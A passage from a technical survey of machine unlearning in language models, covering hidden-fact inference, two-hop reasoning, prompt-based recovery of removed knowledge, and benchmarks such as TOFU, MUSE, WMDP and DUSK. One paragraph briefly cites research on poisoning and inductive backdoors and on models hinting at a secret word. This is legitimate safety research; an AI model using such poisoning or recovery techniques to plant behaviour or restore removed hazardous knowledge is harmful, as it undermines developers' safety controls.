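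GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both models. On three of them, it was no better at predicting held-out examples of the training task, so its advantage there seems to lie in using what it had learned. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's two models may differ in more than size. Within the Llama 3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model was better than the 70-billion-parameter one at reporting the hidden parity values directly.

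GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since found related effects in other settings. In one experiment that Evans describes, a model was trained to choose risky financial options on data that never mentioned risk, and it then described itself as risk-loving. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word that never appears in the training conversations, so a search for the word would find nothing to delete. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) built a poisoning dataset from 90 individually harmless details that match Hitler's biography without uniquely identifying him. These studies broaden the range of things a model can infer, but they use different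 tasks, so they don't tell us how much the 2024 scores would rise with a stronger model.

### From dense evidence to scattered hints

The fine-tuning documents never identified City 50337 as Paris, but GPT-3.5 had already learned much about Paris in pretraining, the original training on a large body of text. It only had to match a new code to a city it knew. A model whose pretraining data left out Paris might infer the location but would not know the city's name. The city experiment is therefore closer to identifying the person behind a pseudonym than to recovering a removed subject.

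The evidence was also unusually concentrated: every document concerned at least one of the five hidden places, and each place had 5,045 documents. In ordinary pretraining data, hints about a fact would be scattered among a huge number of irrelevant texts. Treutlein and colleagues say this could make the inference harder, although the data's greater variety might also help. They thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

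The filtered biology models provide some evidence from pretraining itself. They scored near chance without answer options, which suggests that they couldn't reconstruct the missing answers from the remaining text, though a stronger model might infer more from it. Researchers could test this more directly by pretraining several models on data that never states a chosen fact and varying the number of hints that remain.

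### Combining facts when asked

A model may also learn two facts separately and not connect them until someone asks. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with invented people. One training question establishes that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question is where Russ's spouse was born.

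They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such chains, with 30 paraphrases of each question. For 450 chains, training included the combined question and its answer as practice. For the other 243, the models learned only the two separate facts. The models answered most of the new combined questions correctly when they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though they could recall each fact perfectly.

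So an operator could delete every statement of where Russ's spouse was born, retrain the model, ask it for an immediate answer and conclude that the fact was gone. The same model would state the birthplace if a user asked it to reason step by step. Retraining provides a reference model, but the evaluator still has to decide how to question it, and should question the unlearned model the same way.

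How the facts are arranged in documents matters too. When Balesni and colleagues put both facts in the same training document, Llama 3 8B could sometimes answer the combined question without writing out intermediate steps. Two training sets can therefore contain the same facts and still produce models that differ in what they can infer this way.

The models also did better when they had learned one of the facts in pretraining. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B facts such as an invented person's favorite programming language, then asked it who created that person's favorite language. It recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real-world ones. Without written reasoning, it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly. This setup is probably closer to many real requests, where one premise is obscure and the other is common knowledge.

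It is unclear why this worked when combining two invented facts did not. Models may represent facts from pretraining differently from facts learned in fine-tuning, but Balesni and colleagues point out that this wouldn't explain why a model can combine one fact of each kind. They speculate that models fail because they represent "Hay" differently when it is the answer to one question than when it is the starting point for another. They also warn against treating the failures as a permanent limit. Evans recommends newer posts by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt as a notable update, and the title of one reports that recent models can combine two or three facts without written reasoning. If so, a deletion that kept a conclusion out of an older model's immediate answers may not keep it out of a newer model's, even if both were trained on the same documents.

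### Putting the missing piece in the prompt

Users can also give a model the very knowledge that an operator removed. Language models can learn a task from a description in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this limits what any form of unlearning can achieve. Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned model and $\hat{X}$ the removed material. They claim that a user can find a prompt for which

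$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}),$$

so that the unlearned model handles the material much as the original did. They call this "ununlearning" and point out that it works even after exact unlearning.

In their example, a model learns that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer then removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model must still know about cats, size and stripes to reason about other animals. If a user explains that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could prevent this by also removing the concept of stripes, but the model would then be worse at reasoning about zebras.

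Shumailov and colleagues did not test their argument experimentally, but the filtered biology models behaved as it predicts when they answered questions with a scientific abstract in the prompt. They conclude that a developer who wants to prevent a harmful use must also filter the model's inputs and outputs. They expect these filters to have limits too, since whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. They apply the argument only to controlling what a model can do, and explicitly exclude unlearning requests made for privacy.

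One reply is that this is a fact about how people use a model, not about what its parameters contain, and Bogen and colleagues distinguish the two. A retrained model that picks up information about tigers from a prompt still had none beforehand. Shumailov and colleagues accept that a model never trained on any tiger knowledge is a case of perfect unlearning, so they assume that the reference exists and deny only that it is enough. Eleni Triantafillou, who co-wrote their paper, is also the first author of the later paper that defines forgetting a concept by comparison with such a model.

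The reply is less convincing for the other example, in which a developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data and a user then describes a bomb under another name. The model can still infer a recipe because it learned enough chemistry from the remaining data. The user has described only the goal, so the dangerous details come from the model's parameters. If the requester wanted the recipe gone, deleting only the documents that use the word was too narrow. A tester could distinguish the two cases by checking how much of the answer was already in the prompt.

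## Unlearning benchmarks: which comparison they use and how far forgetting spreads

An unlearning benchmark can measure how closely an unlearned model resembles a reference model trained without the material to be forgotten. Alternatively, it can test the unlearned model with questions about the material and count fewer correct answers as success. The two methods can give different results because a model retrained without the material may still answer some of the questions correctly.

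### Inventing authors to get a clean reference

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made up the facts in *TOFU* to avoid having to find every statement of a real one. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 nonexistent authors. In their first attempt, most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980 and wrote books with words like "echoes" and "whispers" in their titles. To keep such patterns out of the data, the researchers then specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and other attributes. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 question-answer pairs. The benchmark tests how well an unlearning method removes 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

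The reference is the same pretrained model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. The pretraining data contains nothing about any of the authors, so there is no need to repeat the pretraining. The examples named for removal are also the complete concept set, so deleting them and forgetting the authors lead to the same reference.

This is a large part of TOFU's appeal, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. But TOFU also avoids the difficulty with concepts. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that real requests require finding a forget set and then unlearning it, and that TOFU addresses only the unlearning. They had in mind a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article, and they ask what it would mean to forget a former president or a pop star.

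### The truth ratio and the two-sample test

A model may stop reciting an answer but still consider it more likely than false ones. To detect this, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write a paraphrase $\tilde{a}$ of each correct answer and five false answers $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_5$ in the same form. For a question about the genre of an invented author called Carmen Montenegro, the paraphrase gives historical fiction and one of the false answers gives romance. The truth ratio for a question $q$ is

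$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents stop long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. Suppose a model that knows the genre gives the true answer an adjusted probability of 0.8 and the false answers an average of 0.4. Its ratio is 0.5. A model that has never heard of the author might give 0.5 to both, for a ratio of 1.

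The evaluator calculates this ratio for every question about the forgotten authors, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two sets of ratios. If $F_u(r)$ and $F_r(r)$ are the shares of ratios at or below $r$ for the unlearned and reference models, the test finds the largest gap between them:

$$K = \sup_r |F_u(r) - F_r(r)|.$$

The benchmark's main score, forget quality, is the test's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. A low value means the test distinguishes the models. Maini and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B trained on all the authors with a reference trained without 20 of them and got a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-19}$.

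None of the four simple unlearning methods tested reached a p-value of 0.05 with two authors to forget, even after twice the usual training. With ten authors, several runs scored well on forget quality, but the models had lost much of their general usefulness. One unlearned model ended its answer to a question about an author's future plans with "running running running."

Unlearning did the most damage to knowledge similar to what was being forgotten. In one run that targeted ten invented authors, the quality of answers about the other invented authors declined sharply, answers about real authors declined less, and answers about general facts stayed about the same. The invented authors share no facts, so the request did not require this wider damage, and the unlearning method caused it.

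### How a good match can mislead

The truth ratio depends only on the relative probabilities of the answers, so a ruined model that gives every answer a probability of 0.0001 has a ratio of 1, just like the model that was never trained on the author. An evaluator who looked only at the match with the reference could mistake the broken model for a successful one, so Maini and colleagues report usefulness alongside forget quality.

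The p-value also depends on the number of questions, which is 40 for two authors and 400 for twenty. By the usual approximation, the largest gap $K$ must exceed about 0.30 to be significant at the 0.05 level with 40 questions, but only about 0.10 with 400. A gap of 0.2 would therefore pass for two authors and fail for twenty. A high p-value may only mean there were too few questions to detect a difference.

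The formal definition of unlearning compares distributions of models, whereas TOFU compares one unlearned model with one reference. A 2023 unlearning competition came closer to the definition by training and unlearning more than 500 copies of a small model. Maini and colleagues, who created TOFU, rejected this approach because it would take too much computation for language models. They chose the truth ratio partly because two models retrained with different random seeds might give the same answer quite different probabilities.

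A system can closely match the reference on TOFU's test even though nothing has removed the authors from the trained model. The later paper *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, with two authors to forget. Yoon and colleagues classify its method as one that adjusts a model's word scores during text generation and leaves the underlying parameters unchanged. If so, anyone who can run the model without the adjustment gets the original answers back.

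Yoon and colleagues point to several papers that use TOFU's data but drop the retrained model as a reference, judging forgetting instead by whether the model fails to reproduce the answers. By that standard, a model that refuses every question does better than the retrained one. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B knew nothing about the authors in TOFU, but its answers still scored 0.36 out of 1 on ROUGE, a measure of shared wording, because a wrong answer can share many words with the right one.

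### Three benchmarks that reward lower scores

MUSE (Shi et al., 2024) evaluates the removal of whole documents, as in a copyright dispute. It uses a model retrained without those documents as the reference for only some of its criteria. To measure privacy leakage, it compares the success rate of a membership inference attack on the deleted documents with the rate for the retrained model. For reciting the text and answering questions about it, MUSE instead treats a lower ROUGE score as better.

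The privacy comparison judges an unlearned model against a retrained model rather than against guessing. If a deleted news report covers the same event as a page that stays in the training data, the report may resemble text that even the retrained model has seen. Suppose a tester's success score is 0.60 on the retrained model, where 0.50 is guessing. A score of 0.50 on the unlearned model is a sixth below the reference, which means the model has lost some familiarity that it should have kept.

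RWKU (Jin et al., 2024) tests whether models can be made to forget 200 famous people. It supplies neither the documents to forget nor those to retain, so it has no retrained reference. Instead, it measures forgetting with direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences and prompts designed to trick the model into answering. This setup is closer to the case where an operator receives only a name, and it tests knowledge from pretraining. But the scores can't show how well a model that had never trained on the person's documents would answer.

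WMDP, by Li and colleagues (2024), covers hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. A method succeeds if it lowers accuracy on multiple-choice questions without doing too much harm elsewhere. The benchmark doesn't include a reference model, but for the biology questions, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data can serve as one. Those models scored between 34% and 37% on the harder multiple-choice set, where random guessing gives 25%. If lower accuracy counts as better, an unlearned model that scored 25% would beat models that had hardly any training on the subject.

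| Benchmark | What the model must forget | Retrained reference | What counts as success | What the design assumes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | Yes | Truth ratios like the reference's | Finding the forget set |
| MUSE | Whole documents | Yes, for some criteria | Leakage like the reference's, and low scores on recitation and knowledge | Facts that other documents also support |
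| RWKU | Famous people | No | Failure to produce the facts under many kinds of prompt | What a model without the documents would still know |
| WMDP | Hazardous subjects | No | Low accuracy on the subject | Where the subject ends, and what a model can guess |

Someone who wants to keep a model from helping build a weapon can reasonably aim for lower scores. Yoon and colleagues accept that goal but would call it suppression rather than unlearning, because a low score doesn't show that a method matches retraining.

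### When the retrained model should still answer

*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which deleting a document should leave most of its facts in the model. Its five documents, each written in a different style, such as an interview or a list, describe 120 invented professors. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 of its own. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all five documents, then tried to make it forget one. The reference is a model fine-tuned on the other four.

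The table gives scores for answers to questions about three groups of professors. The last column is the average an evaluator would get by asking equally often about each of the 72 people in the deleted document. RMU pushes the model's internal representations of the deleted text in random directions. TAU combines gradient ascent with the task vector method.

| Model | Only in the deleted document | In all five documents | Only in one of the other four | All 72 people in the deleted document |
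|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 96.1 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 82.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 46.3 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 68.3 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 70.9 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 32.5 |

If lower were better in the last column, TAU would rank first and the retrained model would rank below every unlearning method that Jeung and colleagues tested. TAU's low score comes mostly from damage to facts that four other documents still support. To see this, an evaluator has to know which facts the other documents contain, which is easy with invented professors but very hard with text from the web.

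In all nine configurations tested, the unlearned model scored far higher than the retrained model on the forget-only facts and much lower on the shared facts. Part of the damage is due to the stopping rule. Each run continued until the score on facts found only in the other documents fell below 70, well under the retrained model's 84.8, so every method had to do some harm before it was measured. The rule doesn't explain why most methods lowered scores on the shared facts more than on the facts found only in the other documents.

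DUSK also tests whether the model can recite the deleted document, including its descriptions of the shared professors. The retrained model should be able to give the facts about these professors, but not in the document's wording. Most methods reduced recitation much more successfully than they removed the forget-only facts.

DUSK, like TOFU, has a definite reference because the request names a document. A request to forget one of the 60 shared professors would differ because an operator would have to remove that professor from all five documents.

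### Asking for the same fact in another form

Low scores also depend on how a tester asks. A person's year of birth can appear in a sentence, as the answer to a question or as an option in a list. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) use the term "form-dependent bias" for forgetting that works in the form used for unlearning but not in others. To measure it, they created ORT, a benchmark whose targets are famous people, like the 200 in RWKU.

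They compared four methods. They applied gradient ascent and NPO to ordinary passages about each person. Rejection tuning trained the model to answer questions by saying it didn't know. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it to prefer such a refusal to an informative answer. They then tested each model with direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions and questions that required spelling out the answer one character at a time.

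The table shows the average probability, in percent, that Llama3-8B-Instruct gave to the correct answer about the people it was supposed to forget.

| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 46.1 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 42.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5 | 39.5 | 57.2 | 36.3 |
| NPO | 24.5 | 36.1 | 57.5 | 35.1 |
| Rejection tuning | 19.3 | 51.1 | 67.4 | 34.3 |
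| DPO | 23.5 | 56.3 | 68.3 | 37.5 |

The multiple-choice questions test the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank sentences, and the spelled-out answers test the same facts as the direct questions. Gradient ascent cut the probability of the right answer by 49% in fill-in-the-blank sentences but by only 20% in multiple choice. Rejection tuning did best on direct questions, which resemble its training examples, and had almost no effect on multiple choice. Ye and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent and NPO suppress particular tokens, so a model that has become less likely to output "1947" can still answer a multiple-choice question by outputting "A".

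Some of the difference is due to the test formats. A model without the tested knowledge would still give the right one of four options a probability of about 25%. If we subtract 25 points from the scores before and after unlearning, gradient ascent reduces them by 31% instead of 20%. That is still well below its effect on the blanks, but filling in a blank can also involve guessing. One blank follows "Stephen Edwin King (born 1947) is an American", and someone who had never heard of him might well guess "author". A retrained reference would show how much guessing to expect in each format, but ORT doesn't have one.

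For people the model was supposed to remember, rejection tuning lowered the probability of correct answers to direct questions from 58.9% to 30.5%, so the model had partly learned to refuse a type of question. On another model, Mistral-7B, NPO cut spelled-out answers about the forgotten people from 27.4% to 5.6%, but the figure for people it should have remembered also fell, from 26.8% to 7.6%.

Ye and colleagues also propose a method that redirects the model's internal representation of one person to another. After they redirected Stephen King to Donald Trump, the model described King as a businessman and former president. On Llama3, this method lowered the probability of the right answer more than the other four methods did in every form, although the probability was still 54.0% in multiple choice. A low score doesn't show that the model matches one retrained without any mention of King,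 because nothing in the retrained model's data would lead it to give him Trump's biography.

### Training on the same facts in different words

Ye and colleagues varied the questions and left the original training data alone. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, instead fine-tuned models on the same facts written in different ways and then applied the same unlearning methods. They used two datasets, Eval-DU+, which has 862 facts about the 100 invented people from the earlier work on deep unlearning, and TOFU+, which uses the invented authors from TOFU. Each fact had one wording in some training sets and three in others. A further version combined all the facts about a person into one paragraph, with three paraphrases of the paragraph.

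To score a method, Wu and colleagues ran it at increasing strength and plotted how much the model still knew of the facts it should keep against how much it still knew of the facts it should forget. They scaled both to their starting values and measured the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means that the model lost both kinds of knowledge at the same rate, and 1 would mean that it forgot the intended facts without losing any of the others. In each cell below, the first figure is for gradient ascent using one new wording of each fact, and the second is for the task vector method using three new wordings.

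| How the training data stated the facts | Llama2-7B, Eval-DU+ | Gemma2-2B, Eval-DU+ | Llama2-7B, TOFU+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One wording for each fact | 0.62 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.66 | 0.59 / 0.59 |
| Three wordings for facts to forget, one for the rest | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.58 |
| Three wordings for facts to keep, one for the rest | 0.62 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.64 / 0.63 |
| Three wordings for all facts | 0.63 / 0.72 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.65 |
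| Paragraphs, forgetting single facts | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.58 / 0.51 |
| Paragraphs, forgetting everything about a person | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.60 / 0.59 |
| Paragraphs with one fact per sentence, forgetting single facts | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.61 | Not tested |

Unlearning was less effective when the training data included paraphrases of only the facts to forget, and generally more effective when it included paraphrases of only the facts to keep. Paraphrasing both helped overall. Wu and colleagues think that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more organized way. Repetition is another possible explanation, because they kept the number of passes through the data the same, so training on three wordings of a fact also meant training on that fact three times as often.

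Paragraphs made a larger difference. When a fact to forget shared sentences with facts to keep, the methods usually removed both at nearly the same rate. Giving each fact its own sentence mostly solved this, even though the paragraphs contained the same information. A poor benchmark result may therefore be due as much to how the training text was written as to any weakness in the unlearning method.

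Deleting a whole paragraph would remove more than the one fact, as with the wedding announcement about Camila and Xavier, so training a reference model without a single fact would require rewriting the paragraphs that contain it. Wu and colleagues didn't train such a model, so their scores measure how selectively a method forgets rather than how closely it matches retraining.

### When the order of training matters

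Even with a fixed list of examples to forget, an unlearning method may not match the retrained reference model. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that adjust a trained model using only gradients from the forget set, called local methods. A gradient shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error. Gradient ascent and NPO are local in their basic forms. Local methods are popular because they don't need the rest of the training data, but they also have no information about the order in which the model learned that data.

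Yu and colleagues prove their result for linear regression with more parameters than the data can determine. Two models learn from the same two datasets in opposite orders, so they end with slightly different parameters. Both then take gradient ascent steps of size $\eta$ on the same $k$ examples. Let $X_U$ be the matrix with one of these examples in each row, and let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the two models' parameters after $t$ steps. The labels cancel when we subtract one model's update from the other's, which leaves

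$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top X_U\right)^t \Delta_0.$$

The matrix stretches differences in the directions that the forget examples occupy and does not change differences in other directions. If it stretches one direction by a factor of 1.1 at each step, an initial difference of 0.01 in that direction grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps.

Suppose a model matches the reference if the average squared difference between their predictions is at most $\varepsilon$. Two models that both match the same reference differ from each other by at most $4\varepsilon$ on this measure. If two models differ by more than that, at least one of them does not match the reference.

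We can't conclude much about practical unlearning from the proof alone. Gradient ascent eventually ruins a linear model whatever its training order, and sensible operators stop early. A defender of retraining could also argue that each training order has its own retrained reference, so the two models needn't match the same reference.

In their experiments with language models, Yu and colleagues largely avoid both problems. They fine-tuned five models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, TOFU's fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three stayed in the same order. They then tried to unlearn the 4,500 refusal examples. Without the refusal stage, all four training sequences are identical, so they share a single retraining procedure.

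The unlearned models still differed after one pass through the forget set, and often after only a few steps. For Llama3.1-8B, gradient ascent reduced the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusal stage came first but by only 2.9 when it came last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, refusals were hardest to unlearn when the model had just learned them. For two of the larger models, the effect of unlearning on math test accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points with the order of training.

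The training order also affected whether forgetting spread to other wordings. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B two differently worded harmful replies, and a refusal, to each of 40 unsafe requests. They did this in six orders and then unlearned one of the harmful replies. The other harmful wording also became unlikely in two of the orders, but not in the other four. A benchmark that tested only the wording used for unlearning would not detect this difference.

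The experiments did not measure how far each model was from a retrained one, so they show that the same method gives different results for different training histories, but not which result is closest to the reference. The argument also doesn't cover methods that use the retain set, prepare for deletion during training, or take the order of training into account.

This is different from claiming that a concept has no retrained reference. Yu and colleagues' forget set is a fixed list of refusals, so anyone with the other three datasets could train the reference by leaving out the refusal stage. The difficulty is reaching that reference from the trained model using only the forget set. An operator asked to make a model forget Stephen King would first have to decide which documents belong in the forget set, and a method that worked for every order of training would not make that decision easier.

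## Replacement targets defined on the training data's distribution

An operator who can't find every document about a concept may be able to collect a good sample of them. *Distributional Unlearning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo, 2025) uses such samples to define what counts as forgetting. It treats the unwanted material as draws from a probability distribution $p_1$ and the material to keep as draws from another, $p_2$. The operator deletes training examples until the distribution of the remaining data, $p$, is far enough from $p_1$ and close enough to $p_2$. Some unwanted examples can stay if both conditions hold.

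The procedure only chooses which examples to delete. The operator can then retrain the model without them or use any existing unlearning method, and the reference is, as usual, a model retrained without those examples.

### Two distances

Allouah and colleagues measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \int q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\, dx.$$

This is the average, over draws from $q$, of the logarithm of how much more probable the draw is under $q$ than under $p$. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. A distribution $p$ achieves $(\alpha, \varepsilon)$-distributional unlearning if

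$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p) \ge \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p) \le \varepsilon.$$

So $\alpha$ is the least acceptable distance from the unwanted data, and $\varepsilon$ is the greatest acceptable distance from the data to keep.

Swapping the two distributions generally changes the KL divergence. Here the edited distribution always comes second, so the first condition concerns how poorly $p$ predicts typical unwanted examples. Allouah and colleagues chose this order because it is connected to log-loss, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to what actually occurs. If a model of whole documents reproduced $p$ exactly, its average log-loss on unwanted documents would exceed the lowest possible loss by $\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p)$. Rathi and Radford measured something similar when they tested how well their filtered models predicted medical articles.

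### An example with 200 numbers

Suppose a dataset contains 100 unwanted numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and 100 numbers to keep from a normal distribution with mean 3. Both distributions have a variance of 1. After deleting some unwanted numbers, we fit a single normal distribution with variance 1 to the rest, so its mean $\mu$ is the average of the remaining numbers. The divergence between two such distributions is half the squared difference between their means:

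$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p) = \frac{\mu^2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p) = \frac{(\mu - 3)^2}{2}.$$

The table uses the average values we would expect from samples of this size.

| Unwanted numbers deleted | Fitted mean | Divergence from unwanted data | Divergence from data to keep |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 80 at random | 2.5 | 3.125 | 0.125 |
| The 80 furthest from 3 | 2.73 | 3.74 | 0.04 |
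| All 100 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |

Deleting 80 numbers is enough when $\alpha = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, but not when $\alpha = 4$, even if the operator picks the 80 carefully.

Deleting all the unwanted numbers gives $p = p_2$, so any $\alpha$ up to 4.5 is compatible with perfect preservation. To get further from the unwanted data than that, the fitted mean would have to rise above 3, which moves it away from the data to keep. At a mean of 3.5, the two divergences are 6.125 and 0.125. In general, reaching $\alpha$ requires a mean of at least $\sqrt{2\alpha}$. Let $D$ be the divergence of $p_2$ from $p_1$, which is 4.5 here. When $\alpha$ is at least $D$, the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ satisfies

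$$\sqrt{\varepsilon} = \sqrt{\alpha} - \sqrt{D}.$$

Allouah and colleagues prove this formula for normal distributions with the same variance and derive a similar trade-off for exponential families, a wider class of distributions. To go beyond 4.5 in the example, an operator would have to delete some of the numbers they wanted to keep, starting with the lowest. In a spam filter's training data, that would mean deleting legitimate messages because they look a little like spam.

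### Which examples to delete first

The third row of the table uses what Allouah and colleagues call selective removal, which computes the mean of the data to keep, then deletes the unwanted examples furthest from it. The 20 unwanted numbers that remain in our example average about 1.4 instead of 0, so they lower the fitted mean less. Random removal would need about 90 deletions to get the same result.

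Selective removal has a larger advantage over random removal when the two distributions are close together. Under random removal, the remaining unwanted examples are on average as far from the data to keep as before. Their effect on the fitted mean therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to their number, and the divergence shrinks with the square of that number. Under selective removal, the remaining examples are also closer to the data to keep, so for nearby distributions and large deletions, the bound on the divergence shrinks with the fourth power of their number. If random removal could reach a given divergence with a quarter of the unwanted examples left in place, selective removal could reach it with about half left, ignoring constants.

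The finite-sample guarantees are conservative. For 80 random deletions in the example, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability a divergence of at least about 1.6 from the unwanted data and at most about 0.7 from the data to keep. The expected values are much better, at 3.125 and 0.125.

Allouah and colleagues also compared the two strategies in experiments, two of which used simulated normal distributions. For the real datasets, they deleted part of an unwanted group, trained a new classifier and tested how well it still classified that group. The unwanted groups were spam text messages, photographs of cats, and online comments containing any of five common swear words. The next table shows what percentage of the group they had to delete to halve the classifier's success on it. For the simulated data, the goal was half the divergence that complete deletion would give.

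| Data | Random removal | Selective removal | Reduction in deletions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal distributions, means 0 and 0.5 | 65% | 18% | 72% |
| Normal distributions, means 0 and 5 | 65% | 50% | 23% |
| Comments with swear words | 100% | 85% | 15% |
| Spam messages | 90% | 75% | 17% |
| Photographs of cats | 80% | 50% | 38% |

The real datasets have no obvious measure of distance, so Allouah and colleagues tried several. The figures for selective removal come from whichever measure worked best. On the comments, only two of the four alternatives clearly beat random removal, so the operator also has to choose the measure.

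The conference version, *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2026), describes a domain's influence as often concentrated in a small subset of its examples. The results on text give this limited support, since halving the classifier's success required deleting most of the unwanted group, even with the best measures.

Halving is also a weak standard for forgetting. A classifier that recognizes half as many cats has still learned a good deal about cats, whereas one trained with no examples labeled "cat" would not learn to give that label. The partial deletions did little harm elsewhere, however. Accuracy on the other nine kinds of photograph stayed at around 82%, and deleting up to 60% of the comments with swear words barely affected performance on the remaining comments. Deleting all the comments with swear words caused a sharp drop, because swearing helps a classifier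 learn to recognize toxic comments.

### Guessing where an example came from

*Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with a test. A tester receives one example and decides whether it came from the edited distribution $p$ or the unwanted distribution $p_1$. Attributing an example from $p$ to $p_1$ is a false alarm, or type I error, and attributing an example from $p_1$ to $p$ is a miss, or type II error. If the tester can keep both error rates low, the edited data no longer looks much like the unwanted data.

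A tester can always reduce one error by accepting more of the other. For distributions $P$ and $Q$, the trade-off function gives the lowest possible miss rate when the false-alarm rate is at most $a$:

$$T(P, Q)(a) = \inf_{\varphi} \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[1 - \varphi] : \mathbb{E}_P[\varphi] \le a \big\},$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the probability that the tester attributes example $x$ to $Q$. The operator chooses two benchmark curves, $f_d$ for removal and $f_c$ for preservation, and the edited data must satisfy

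$$T(p, p_1) \le f_d \quad \text{and} \quad T(p, p_2) \ge f_c$$

at every false-alarm rate. One natural way to choose a benchmark is to take two normal distributions with variance 1 and means a chosen distance apart. The edited data must then be at least as easy to distinguish from the unwanted data as the first pair is, and at least as hard to distinguish from the data to keep as the second pair is.

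For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means $s$ apart, the lowest miss rate at a false-alarm rate of $a$ is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(1-a) - s)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$. The table uses this formula for the 200 numbers, with $a = 5\%$.

| Unwanted numbers deleted | Misses when the alternative is the unwanted data | Misses when the alternative is the data to keep |
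|---|---:|---:|
| None | 56% | 56% |
| 80 at random | 20% | 87% |
| All 100 | 9% | 95% |

A good deletion has a low number in the middle column and a high number in the last column. After complete deletion, the tester does no better than guessing, which would miss 95%, so it can't distinguish the edited data from the data to keep. The tester still misses 9% of unwanted examples because the two original distributions overlap. These error rates are for single draws from the distributions, whereas a membership inference attack tests a trained model.

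For normal distributions with the same variance, the new definition doesn't change which trade-offs are possible. If the unwanted distribution $p_1$ has mean 0, $p_2$ has mean 3, and $p$ may be at most $c$ from $p_2$, then $p$ can be at most $3 + c$ from $p_1$. Halving the squares of these distances gives the earlier curve. But deleting unwanted numbers leaves data whose expected mean is between 0 and 3, so if that mean is $c$ below 3, it is only $3 - c$ from the unwanted mean. Pandey and Kulkarni use the term "information-computation gap" for the difference between what is possible in theory and what their bounds guarantee for a deletion procedure.

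The test-based definition is more general than the first one. Edited data that meets it also meets the KL conditions, with $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ set by the benchmark pairs. The same holds for any other measure of divergence that processing the data can't increase. Pandey and Kulkarni also work out the possible trade-offs for several other families of distributions, including Poisson distributions, which can describe how often a word appears in a text. They show how to combine the two requirements when an operator has to remove both toxic text and inappropriate images, assuming the text and images are independent.

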